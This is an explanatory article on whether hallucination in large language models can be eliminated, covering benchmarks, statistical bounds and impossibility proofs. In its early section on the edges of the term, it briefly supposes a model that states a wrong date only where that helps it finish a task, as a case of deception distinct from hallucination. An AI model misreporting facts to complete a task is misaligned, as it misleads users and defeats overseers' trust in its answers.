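# Can hallucination in large language models be eliminated without losing capability?

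## What is a hallucination, and how often do current models produce one?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents and write software. Some of what they produce is false, but it reads as fluently and confidently as the rest. Researchers use the word *hallucination* for a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

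*New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, lists a range of known cases. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, fabricated passages in transcripts of medical conversations. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, with legal consequences for the airline. Legal filings have included invented citations.

### Where the edges of the term lie

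Some researchers prefer the term "confabulation", the clinical word for false memories that a patient reports in good faith. The good faith makes the comparison useful, because a hallucination, unlike a lie, doesn't require saying something one believes is false in order to mislead. A false sentence alone doesn't show whether a model is hallucinating or lying, so one has to look at its other answers. If a model gives the right date whenever someone asks for it directly, and a wrong date only where that helps it finish a task, ignorance is a poor explanation. The distinction matters because giving a model better knowledge, or making it more willing to admit what it doesn't know, should reduce hallucination but would do little about deception.

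Fiction written on request is easier to exclude. If a user asks for a short story about a lighthouse keeper, the model will invent the keeper and the lighthouse, but it isn't presenting them as fact. The same sentences in a draft encyclopedia entry would be hallucinations, so the label depends on the setting as well as the words.

A model can also make mistakes without asserting anything false, for instance by overrunning a word limit or writing code that is too slow, and these are not hallucinations. Miscounts and arithmetic slips are harder to classify. "There are five mugs on the table", when there are four, is false, plausible and stated as fact, so it meets the definition. But a miscount comes from a botched procedure, while an invented court case comes from a missing fact, and a fix for one may not fix the other. Benchmarks differ in which of these errors they count, which explains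 some of the disagreement between them.

Hallucinations also differ in whether they contradict the world or lack support in a source the model was given. Support in the source is called *grounding*, and a grounded statement can still be false. Suppose a doctor's letter gives a dose of 50 mg where the right dose is 5 mg, and someone asks a model to summarise the letter. A summary that gives the dose as 50 mg is grounded but false, while one that gives it as 5 mg is true but ungrounded. Whisper's invented passages were ungrounded because nothing in the sound recording supported them. A chatbot that makes up a historical date without a source document contradicts the world.

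### A few terms of measurement

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. *Post-training* is all later training, which turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and answers questions. In post-training, developers can also teach the model *abstention*, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

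When a model can abstain, there is more than one way to measure how often it is right. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 30. Its *coverage*, the share of questions it answers at all, is 70%. Its *accuracy*, the share of all questions it answers correctly, is 60%, with abstentions counted as not correct. Of the answers it gave, about 86% were right. Someone selling the model could truthfully quote the 86%, even though the model failed to help with 40 of the 100 questions.

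*Calibration* is agreement between a model's confidence, stated or implied, and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a thousand answers with 80% confidence, about 800 are correct and about 200 are false. Calibration doesn't remove these errors, but it helps readers judge how much to rely on an answer.

### What it would mean to eliminate the problem

People who disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated without losing capability are often answering different questions.

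Strictly, "eliminate" means that a model never makes a false statement. No test can confirm that. If a tester checks 3,000 answers and finds no errors, the standard 95% statistical bound still allows a true error rate of about one in 1,000. In the looser sense that engineers use for bridges and aircraft, it means pushing the rate below a stated limit and showing the evidence. The strict standard is trivial to meet if nothing else matters, because a program that replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates.

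People also want the result to be *reliable*, which can mean right on average or right on every run. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. If a model gets each step of a task right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, a chain of 23 steps is more likely than not to contain a mistake. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, raises the same worry about software agents that work through many steps unsupervised.

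Finally, capability can mean the number of questions a system answers correctly, the range of tasks it will take on, or its speed and cost. A help desk bot that only repeats vetted answers about parking permits could be nearly free of error, but it would handle very few tasks. A system that checks every answer five times might keep both its range and its correct answers, but it would be slower and more expensive. A method can therefore succeed under one of these definitions and fail under another, so when a method is claimed to succeed, it helps to check what the system stopped doing.

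### Hard questions of fact

The most informative current numbers comparing correct and wrong answers come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that tests both recall and the recognition of gaps in knowledge. Jackson, Keating and two colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Its 6,000 questions come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

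Artificial Analysis now runs a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its net score is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and abstentions neither raise nor lower it. The score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. The separate hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

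Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads on accuracy with 79% and on net score with 67. Those two figures are enough to work out the rest. If 79% of answers were right and the net score is 67, then about 12% were wrong. That leaves 9% partial or abstained. The model missed 21 questions in every 100 and gave a wrong answer to 12 of those, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. (Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 51% to 63%.)

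A rate of 57% means that when Fable doesn't produce the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it declines to answer. It doesn't mean that most of its answers are false, since about 87% of the answers it gives are right. Because the rate leaves out everything the model got right, it can make a more knowledgeable model look worse. Like Fable, a model with only 20% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 15% would give 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its rate would be almost four times lower, even though it would be far less useful.

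At the other end of the table, Artificial Analysis gives two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, a hallucination rate of 4%. Both answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, which holds the top three places on net score at different effort settings. The third-place score is 64, so neither Gemini model can score above that. With a 4% hallucination rate, a net score of 64 or less means an accuracy of about 66% at most, which is at least 13 points or so below Fable.

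The next table compares these cases and two hypothetical systems. Figures are per 100 questions, except for the rates and net scores.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest effort | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Imaginary: same correct answers, a wrong guess at everything else | 79 | 21 | 0 | 100% | 58 |
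| A model with a 4% rate, near the highest accuracy the ranking allows | 65 | 1.4 | 33.6 | 4% | 64 |
| Imaginary: a program that never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

The third row is an upper limit for the Gemini models, and their actual results may sit well below it. Even so, it gives a feel for the exchange. Compared with Fable, such a model would avoid ten or eleven false answers per 100 questions and give up fourteen correct ones. Some users would take that deal at once. Net score sets one wrong answer against one right one, and a pharmacist might want a much harsher penalty. (How scoring rules encourage guessing is a subject for later.)

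The 14-point difference in accuracy can't be attributed to caution alone, because the models come from different companies and contain different knowledge. If Google's model contains fewer of the facts in question, its accuracy would be lower no matter how often it guessed. Measuring the effect of caution on accuracy would require taking a single model and varying only how readily it abstains.

LFM3-1.7B ranks third on the hallucination table, at 8%. As its name indicates, it has only 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold whatever a model has learned, so it has little room for obscure facts. Artificial Analysis (2025) cited Elon Musk's figure of 3 trillion for xAI's Grok 4, well over a thousand times as many, and suggested that this size might explain why Grok 4 then led on accuracy. If LFM3-1.7B got, say, 10 questions in 100 right, its 8% rate would mean about 7 wrong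 answers and 83 partial answers or abstentions. This is fine behaviour for a small model, and better than making up answers. But a low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence that anyone has solved the problem, because a model can reach it by answering hardly any questions.

When the first version of the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Anthropic ranked well then because of its low hallucination rate, while OpenAI and xAI ranked well because of their accuracy. A year later, Anthropic's best model leads on accuracy, but its hallucination rate looks high on its own.

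The difference between "slightly above zero" and 67 doesn't measure a year's progress, because the two scores come from different sets of questions. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to tell good models apart, and most models score lower on the new set. There still seems to have been a real gain, since the newer figure comes from the harder test, but its size is unknown. Memorised answers don't seem to explain it. Across 86 models at the launch of v1.1 in October 2026, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and public scores were 0.2 points lower on average.

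The benchmark's questions are difficult by design, so the 12% figure doesn't estimate how often Fable is wrong in an ordinary conversation. The benchmark also checks statements against facts about the world, so it doesn't measure grounding, which is whether an answer is faithful to its source documents. Artificial Analysis runs a separate test for that, in which graders check work on 120 private legal tasks from the firm Harvey against each task's source documents. Work that contains one material hallucination earns no credit, even if it meets every other criterion, which is much stricter than a net score and much closer to the standard a law firm would apply.

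### Easy questions, many times over

Average scores on hard questions don't show whether a model is reliable in the sense of being right on every run. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly. Google DeepMind released the benchmark, which contains 544 elementary prompts, on 24 November 2026. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, an older test of expert knowledge. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

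The prompts come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The main measure counts a family as passed only if the model gets all four prompts right on all four attempts, so one wrong answer out of sixteen fails the family. The models had no web search and could not run code.

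Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five got between 96% and 98% of prompts right on a single try, and they could answer every prompt family correctly at least some of the time. On the sixteen-answer measure, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% of prompts on a single try to 92.4% of families, according to Faisal. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%. So if a model must be right on every run, no current model fully passes, even on questions that most adults would find easy.

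If Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of error on each answer, it would give sixteen answers without a mistake about 70% of the time (0.978 to the sixteenth power). It did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families where it fails repeatedly. Clustered errors are easier to find in testing and guard against than errors that could occur anywhere, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone who would accept a stated bound.

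The errors cluster mostly in images, with failures of visual perception making up 73% of the wrong answers. In Rojas's breakdown, misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image accounted for 31% of the errors, and miscounted objects for 23%. Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text and symbols. This fits the earlier remark about botched procedures, since longer reasoning can repair a slip in a calculation but can't do much for a model that misread the picture.

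Some of these failures clearly aren't hallucinations. Thirteen of the 136 families test whether a model follows restrictive instructions, such as a formatting rule, and a model can fail those without stating a falsehood. The miscounted mugs technically meet the definition. Failures on false-premise questions, where the model has to notice that the question assumes something untrue, are more central examples of hallucination. They were among the types of failure the team started from when it designed the exam.

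The exam also overstates everyday unreliability by design. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one model on a panel of five got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures with what they call "shock value", absurd enough to surprise anyone who has seen the model do something hard. Models would score higher on a random sample of easy questions. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the exam, according to Faisal.

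The two benchmarks rank models differently. Fable 5.2, which is first on AA-Omniscience, passed 73.7% of families here, while Gemini 4 Carbon, which has a 4% hallucination rate, passed 80.5% (Faisal). Knowing many facts, declining to answer when a fact is missing, and reading a picture the same way sixteen times in a row seem to be fairly separate skills.

### Invented references

The newest models, at least, have almost stopped inventing citations. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews and checked whether each cited work existed. Fifty-five per cent of the citations were fake, a result that became widely known.

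Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invent references, though some still do. In a blog post about the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) interprets the results as showing that the best current models never or almost never invent one.

The citation test was one of 50 that Queen and Zou, at Stanford, ran on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. Each test repeated the set-up behind a widely cited finding about language models. For each finding, they fitted a trend across release dates and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3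 had grown stronger. The expired findings include fabricated citations, miscounted letters and facts lost in the middle of long documents.

"Expired" describes the trend across models, so an expired effect can still be strong in an individual model. Someone using an old or very cheap model may still have the problems that users had in 2023. More importantly for the question of elimination, two problems related to fake citations are among the 17 effects that only weakened. These are hallucinations in niche domains and invented names of software packages.

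Subject matter made a difference even with older models. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a 2025 study by Volk and colleagues in which ChatGPT fabricated only 0.6% of its academic references when answering questions about science with a broad, settled consensus. The 55% and 0.6% figures involve different models and different topics, so they alone can't show how much each contributed to the gap.

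Fake references still appear in the papers people publish. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large repositories, including arXiv and PubMed Central. The number of references to works that don't exist rose sharply once language models came into wide use. A conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932. These references were especially common in fields that adopted AI quickly, in manuscripts whose wording shows signs of AI assistance, and among small, early-career teams. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

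The two results are compatible. Queen and Zou measured a rate on one fixed set of prompts, in models as recent as September 2026. Yin counted the cases that had accumulated in the literature by the end of 2025, when authors were using older models with their own prompts and often, it seems, not checking the references. Even a low rate can also produce a large count when models are used an enormous number of times. Repeating the audit on papers from late 2026 would show whether the newer models have reduced the count.

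## Why does learning from text lead a model to state falsehoods?

A model that learns from false text will repeat some of it, but cleaner text wouldn't solve the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining pushes a model towards falsehoods even when every sentence it learns from is true.

Language models state falsehoods because pretraining rewards them for predicting text well, and a good prediction can be false when asserted as fact. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after someone types "tuna". The suggestion is helpful because many people do type that next. But a program that composed whole messages this way, about who ate what for lunch and where, would produce plausible messages,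 almost all of them false.

Birthdays work the same way. From obituaries and biographies, a model learns that a date follows "was born on", how to spell the months, and that 31 June doesn't exist. Einstein's birthday appears many times in that text. If someone's birthday never appears, the model can predict that a date comes next but not which one, so its best prediction gives each day of the year about one chance in 365. When it writes by sampling from its predictions, it produces a date that is nearly always wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier preprint of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

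### From recognising true statements to producing them

To turn this intuition into a theorem, Kalai and colleagues compare producing valid statements with telling valid statements from invalid ones. The second task is an ordinary classification problem, like sorting photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and statisticians have studied for decades why classifiers make mistakes.

A finite list of plausible texts can be split into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. Saying "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text comes only from V. A pretrained model gives each text on the list a probability, and *err* is the total probability it gives to the texts in E, which is how often it would state a falsehood if it wrote freely.

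Now set the model a test, which the researchers call "Is-It-Valid". Half the test items are texts drawn from the same source as the training data, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random from E, each with the same chance. Nobody built the model to sort them, but its probabilities can do the job: label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is *err_iiv*. Theorem 1 links the two rates:

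err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is tiny when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model produces texts that the rule labels valid and how often those texts occur in the training source. If they make up 85% of the model's output and 80% of the source, δ is 5%.

To illustrate the formula, suppose the source consists of birthday statements about 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often, and the model has learned 800 of the dates. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors, since each person has 364 wrong dates. For each of the 200 people whose birthdays it doesn't know, the model spreads a probability of 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000. The rule therefore rejects every statement about these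 people, including the 200 true ones, which make up 10% of the test. So err_iiv is 10%, δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 20% minus about 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, just under 20%, because a random guess is right once in 365 times.

The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Above it, the rule's mistakes are falsehoods that it labels valid. The model gives each one a probability above 1/|E|, while the test draws it with probability 1/(2|E|), so each counts at least twice as much in err as in err_iiv. Below the threshold, the mistakes are true texts that the rule rejects. If δ is zero, the model writes below-threshold texts exactly as often as the source contains them. Almost all of that output must be false, because there are only |V| true texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

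### Why training keeps δ small

A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and neither does one that recites random passages from its error-free training data. A theorem that ruled out either program would be wrong, and δ keeps this theorem from doing so. In the birthday example, the reciting program would mention only the 800 people it had read about, so all of its output would be statements that make up 80% of the source. That makes δ 20%, which cancels the bound completely.

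Pretraining discourages this escape. Its standard objective, cross-entropy, penalises a model for giving low probability to text that occurs. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every above-threshold text by a number s close to 1, then rescaling so the total stays at 100%. They calculate that, at s = 1, the penalty changes with s at a rate of size δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s in one direction would make the model a better predictor, so training has not yet reached even a local optimum. The argument requires only that the model be flexible enough to make this simple adjustment.

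The available measurements are consistent with this, though they are indirect. OpenAI's own tests in 2023 found that the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated and that the model was less so after reinforcement learning. As Kalai and Vempala note, those tests used multiple-choice questions, so they did not measure how often the model produces particular statements when writing freely.

### Facts that appear only once

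The invented case assumed that the model had missed 200 birthdays. With a real corpus, researchers have to use the text itself to estimate how much it leaves out. Alan Turing found a way to do this, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If a birdwatcher's log has 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. This is because, if you cross out one sighting at random, its species appears nowhere else in the log in exactly 20 cases out of 100.

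Kalai and colleagues apply this Good–Turing estimate to what they call arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, so that knowing some of them doesn't help with the others. A singleton is a question whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. Their Theorem 3 holds with at least 99% probability:

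err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The researchers conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The approximation is less accurate for small collections. With a million training examples, the term containing N lowers the guaranteed error rate by almost 12 percentage points, to only about 8%. With a billion examples, the guaranteed rate is about 19%. The lower figure for small collections reflects a looser bound, not better performance by models with less data.

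The number of singletons matters because it indicates how many other facts never appeared in the text. The result doesn't imply that models get the singletons themselves wrong, since a model could memorise every one of them.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* contains the main step of the proof. If an answer never appeared in training, the finished model cannot depend on it, so we can treat the right answer as if it were drawn at random after training ends. The Is-It-Valid rule therefore has an error rate of one half on unseen facts. These facts add half their share to the rule's overall error rate, and the factor of 2 in Theorem 1 raises that to their full share.

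The supplement also describes a model that does almost exactly this badly. It memorises every answer it has seen. On the remaining questions, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. This explains why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. Those words reflect what the writers didn't know, and a model doesn't learn where its own gaps are by copying how often the writers used them.

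Nearly all country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound no longer requires any errors. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version of the bound, which covered neither prompts nor abstentions and called facts seen once "monofacts". They contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones such as 17 < 252,395, which a model can work out from a rule, so there is no statistical reason for it to get them wrong. They also argue that even a corpus the size of the web would contain many singletons, because in many kinds of data the share of items that occur only once stays constant as the collection grows, and because developers remove duplicates from their training text.

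### Testing the bound on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, first tested the relationship on bigram models, which choose each item from the one before it and are small enough to control. They trained the models on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often records repeated to move the monofact rate from 0% to 100%. As the monofact rate rose, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

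The hallucination rate rose with the monofact rate, as predicted, but with a slope of one half rather than one. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration from the monofact rate, because miscalibration rose too. A count of singletons alone therefore can't determine the hallucination rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact coefficients varied considerably with the model's type, its size and the data, and they limited their conclusion to the qualitative pattern.

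They then trained four small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, on invented biographies. Again, fewer one-off facts meant fewer hallucinations. They also deliberately worsened the calibration by repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training. In a model called T5-Small, hallucinations fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy stayed at its earlier level, but without the repetition it would have kept rising slowly.

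The 40% figure probably doesn't apply to chatbots. Two of the four models tested were versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to a chatbot's. In those two, late repetition increased hallucination, and repetition at the start of training reduced it by only 8–10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start bringing up the repeated facts unprompted. The paper's two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, so few people without a stake in the theory have scrutinized the test. The test also didn't use a commercial model's training corpus. Nobody has measured the 20% figure for birthdays, which is an illustration.

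### Other causes

Rarity is only one reason why a model may fail to tell true statements from false ones. By Theorem 1, any other reason will also lead to errors in what a calibrated model writes. Kalai and colleagues list several such reasons in the preprint.

A model may represent text in a form that hides the answer. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. The question contains all the information needed, but models receive text in chunks, called tokens. The word arrives as something like D/EEP/SEE/K, so the model doesn't see most of its letters separately. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. This cause can be fixed and largely has been. Queen and Zou found that miscounting letters is among the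 problems that have expired.

One well-known cause is errors in the training data. Models trained on conspiracy theories repeat some of them, although post-training reduces this. Models can also state falsehoods when a prompt is unlike their training text. For example, the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may rarely occur in training text, and some models answer it wrongly.

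The answers to some questions are too hard to compute. If an encryption system is secure, no efficient program can tell the correct decryption of a message from a random one. A calibrated model that has learned to answer decryption requests will therefore almost always be wrong, however much text it was trained on, although "I don't know" would still be a valid reply.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, add limited memory to this list. They compare a model with a Bloom filter, a data structure that records which items belong to a set and saves space by sometimes reporting that an item belongs when it doesn't. They prove that when true facts are rare among plausible claims, a model short of memory similarly uses it most efficiently by giving some falsehoods high confidence, rather than by forgetting some facts or abstaining on them. This holds even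 with perfect data and optimal training. Their result covers facts that the model has read, so it applies where the singleton bound doesn't.

Invented references seem to be such a case. Academics want people to notice their work, so a published paper is usually listed on web pages and CVs, in indexes and in other papers' bibliographies. Few references should appear only once in the training data, so the bound gives no reason to expect models to invent them. Yet invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations of 2023. Kalai and Vempala suspected limited capacity, given how much else a model has to store. In 2026 Kalai and colleagues blamed poor representation, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

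Later developments fit this account fairly well. If nothing in the statistics requires fake references, better models should be able to stop producing them, and the newest ones nearly have. Errors in niche domains, where one-off facts must be common, have lessened but persist. But post-training also changed over those years, so we can't tell from the trend which cause mattered most.

### How far the assumptions hold

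The theorem about arbitrary facts assumes there is only one way to state each fact. In practice, a fact can be worded in many ways, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to make errors more frequent.

The assumption that facts are independent is more doubtful, and if it fails, the conclusion is weaker. A model that has read that someone left school in 1998 can guess her year of birth to within a year or two without having seen it. Links like this let a model get unseen facts right more often than chance, so the true minimum could be lower than the bound. Kalai and Vempala concede this for their own version. In their example about lunches, a model might hallucinate less if people had predictable habits, because it could learn the pattern.

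The most important restriction is that the bound applies only to calibrated models, which pretraining tends to produce, and a developer can give up calibration. Doing so may not help much on its own. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used the 2023 framework to study any model that gives probability to statements outside its training data, calibrated or not. Such a model hallucinates with high probability because true statements are rare among the unseen ones and, by assumption, nothing distinguishes them from false ones. A larger corpus alone doesn't prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

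That assumption again limits the result to arbitrary facts. A model can correctly state an inequality that nobody has written before, because it can learn the rule. The difference between arbitrary facts and those that follow a rule matters most where new statements are the goal. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) starts from the same bound to study discovery.

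Finished assistants can also avoid errors by saying "I don't know" in the right places. Training the model that knew 800 birthdays out of 1,000 to abstain on the other 200 would eliminate its errors. The model would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it would write "I don't know" far more often than its training source does, but perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense, because it would be right every time it claimed to know. The proof that pretraining produces falsehoods therefore does not rule out honest confidence in the finished product. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the preprint, Vempala (2025) said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero, and that it hasn't because tests punish "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

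## Has it been proved that hallucination cannot be eliminated?

Researchers have proved that hallucination cannot be eliminated under some technical definitions, but not under the ordinary one, by which a model that replies "I don't know" has not hallucinated. Most of the proofs either require the system to answer every question or count declining to answer as an error. Systems that may decline still face a limit on how many questions they can answer without ever being wrong.

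The statistical bound for calibrated models doesn't settle the matter either. Kalai and Vempala warned that their version "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

### The diagonal argument

The best-known proof is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). The paper treats a language model as a program that accepts any text and always returns some text after a finite time. It assumes that every input s has exactly one correct output, f(s), and the function f is the ground truth. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, however many training examples it has seen, its output still differs from f(s) on some input s. This definition counts any wrong output as a hallucination, plausible or not, including "I don't know" unless that is the correct output.

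The proof uses a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. It starts with a table that has a row for every model on some list and a column for every possible input. Each cell contains the model's output for that input. Here is the corner of such a table for four imaginary models whose outputs are single digits.

| | Input s₀ | Input s₁ | Input s₂ | Input s₃ |
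|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model h₀ | **4** | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Model h₁ | 5 | **2** | 1 | 5 |
| Model h₂ | 5 | 3 | **6** | 5 |
| Model h₃ | 5 | 3 | 7 | **8** |
| Ground truth f | 5 | 3 | 7 | 9 |

The bottom row is the ground truth, formed by adding one to each digit on the bold diagonal. Model h₀ is therefore wrong on s₀, h₁ is wrong on s₁, and so on down the list, however long it is. The ground truth is computable because a program can run model number i on input number i and add one to the result.

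The rows can also stand for one model at successive stages of training. At each stage, the model in the table has learned one more answer but still fails on the next input. More training doesn't fix this, because at every stage the model's answer to at least one input differs from the ground truth.

This gives the paper's first theorem: for any list of models that a program can generate, some computable ground truth makes all of them hallucinate at every stage of training. According to Xu and colleagues, one such list includes all existing language models, because their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. With a small change to the construction, each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The ground truth on input number i now has to differ from the outputs of all the models up to number i. The bottom row above already does this, so h₀ is wrong in all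 four columns and h₁ in the last three.

A single model and its training stages also form a list, so for every computable model there is a computable ground truth on which it makes infinitely many errors. No prompting technique or self-checking can change that. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real world, so hallucination can't be eliminated in the real world either.

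That last step is the weak one, because the proof defines the ground truth in terms of the model's own answers. A different model could get everything right. The ground truth is computable, so a program that computes it counts as a language model by the paper's definition and never hallucinates about it. The theorem rules out a single model that would learn the truth in every conceivable world, but users need one that is right in this world, where facts such as the boiling point of ethanol don't depend on a model's answers.

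Another theorem in the paper concerns orderings, such as a ranking of films or the sequence of historical events. For every model, there is a computable ordering on which the model keeps getting new comparisons wrong after training on other comparisons from the same ordering. But if the earlier comparisons don't determine the next one, the model lacks the information to answer, and an honest reply would be "I don't know".

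Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can refuse any number of questions, and that one that never answers will never hallucinate. They reply that any model that answers some question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. They also accept that the theorem doesn't apply to models with databases, search or programmed guardrails, which get information about the truth from sources other than training examples.

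### Tasks that take too long

The paper also names tasks that would take models too long to complete. One is to list every string of length n made from two characters. There are 2ⁿ such strings, more than a quadrillion when n = 50, so a model whose running time grows only as a power of n cannot list them all once n is large enough. Another is to decide whether statements in Presburger arithmetic, which covers whole numbers with addition but not multiplication, are true. In the worst case, the time needed grows as an exponential of an exponential. Neither claim depends on an unproved assumption.

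Two other tasks on the list are deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target and deciding whether a logical formula can be true. For these, the claim that fast models must fail depends on P ≠ NP, the unproven conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

These are limits on capability, and they would apply to any computer program under the same time limit. They don't force a model to state a falsehood. A model asked for a quadrillion strings can reply that the list is too long to write.

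### The halting problem and internal disagreement

Banerjee and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion by another route. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025), Banerjee and colleagues reduce detecting a model's own hallucinations to this halting problem. They also use Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model can't verify its answers, because its training set is incomplete. Karpowicz interprets this as showing that exhaustive fact-checking is impossible.

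*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives a related proof. Suppose a model is asked whether programs stop, and it gives the right answer a probability above one half for all but finitely many programs. Someone could then solve the halting problem by storing the exceptions in a table and using the model for everything else. Since the halting problem cannot be solved, every model must fail on infinitely many programs.

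Here, too, refusing to answer counts as failing, because the score depends on how much probability the model gives to the right answer. A model that replies "I can't tell whether this program stops" would score badly without saying anything false. Similarly, a fact-checker can't sort every statement correctly, but it can keep out every falsehood by blocking whatever it fails to confirm. It would also block many true statements.

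Karpowicz's own theorem instead concerns how a model combines the knowledge stored in its parts. He treats the parts as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge and competing to shape the answer. Ideally, the bidders would report their knowledge truthfully, the combined answer would carry no more confidence than they supplied, every relevant bidder would contribute, and the answer would be the best that their knowledge allows. He proves that no way of combining the reports can guarantee all four conditions when the bidders compete over a fact they all hold.

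A second version of the theorem uses probabilities, and the conflict there comes from Jensen's inequality, a standard mathematical result. For example, suppose two parts of the model give the next word probabilities of 90% and 50%, and the model averages them to 70%. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, the two forecasts receive penalties of 0.11 and 0.69, an average of 0.40, while the combined forecast receives only 0.36. Karpowicz interprets a gap of this kind as confidence that the parts didn't supply. The gap disappears if the parts give the word the same probability.

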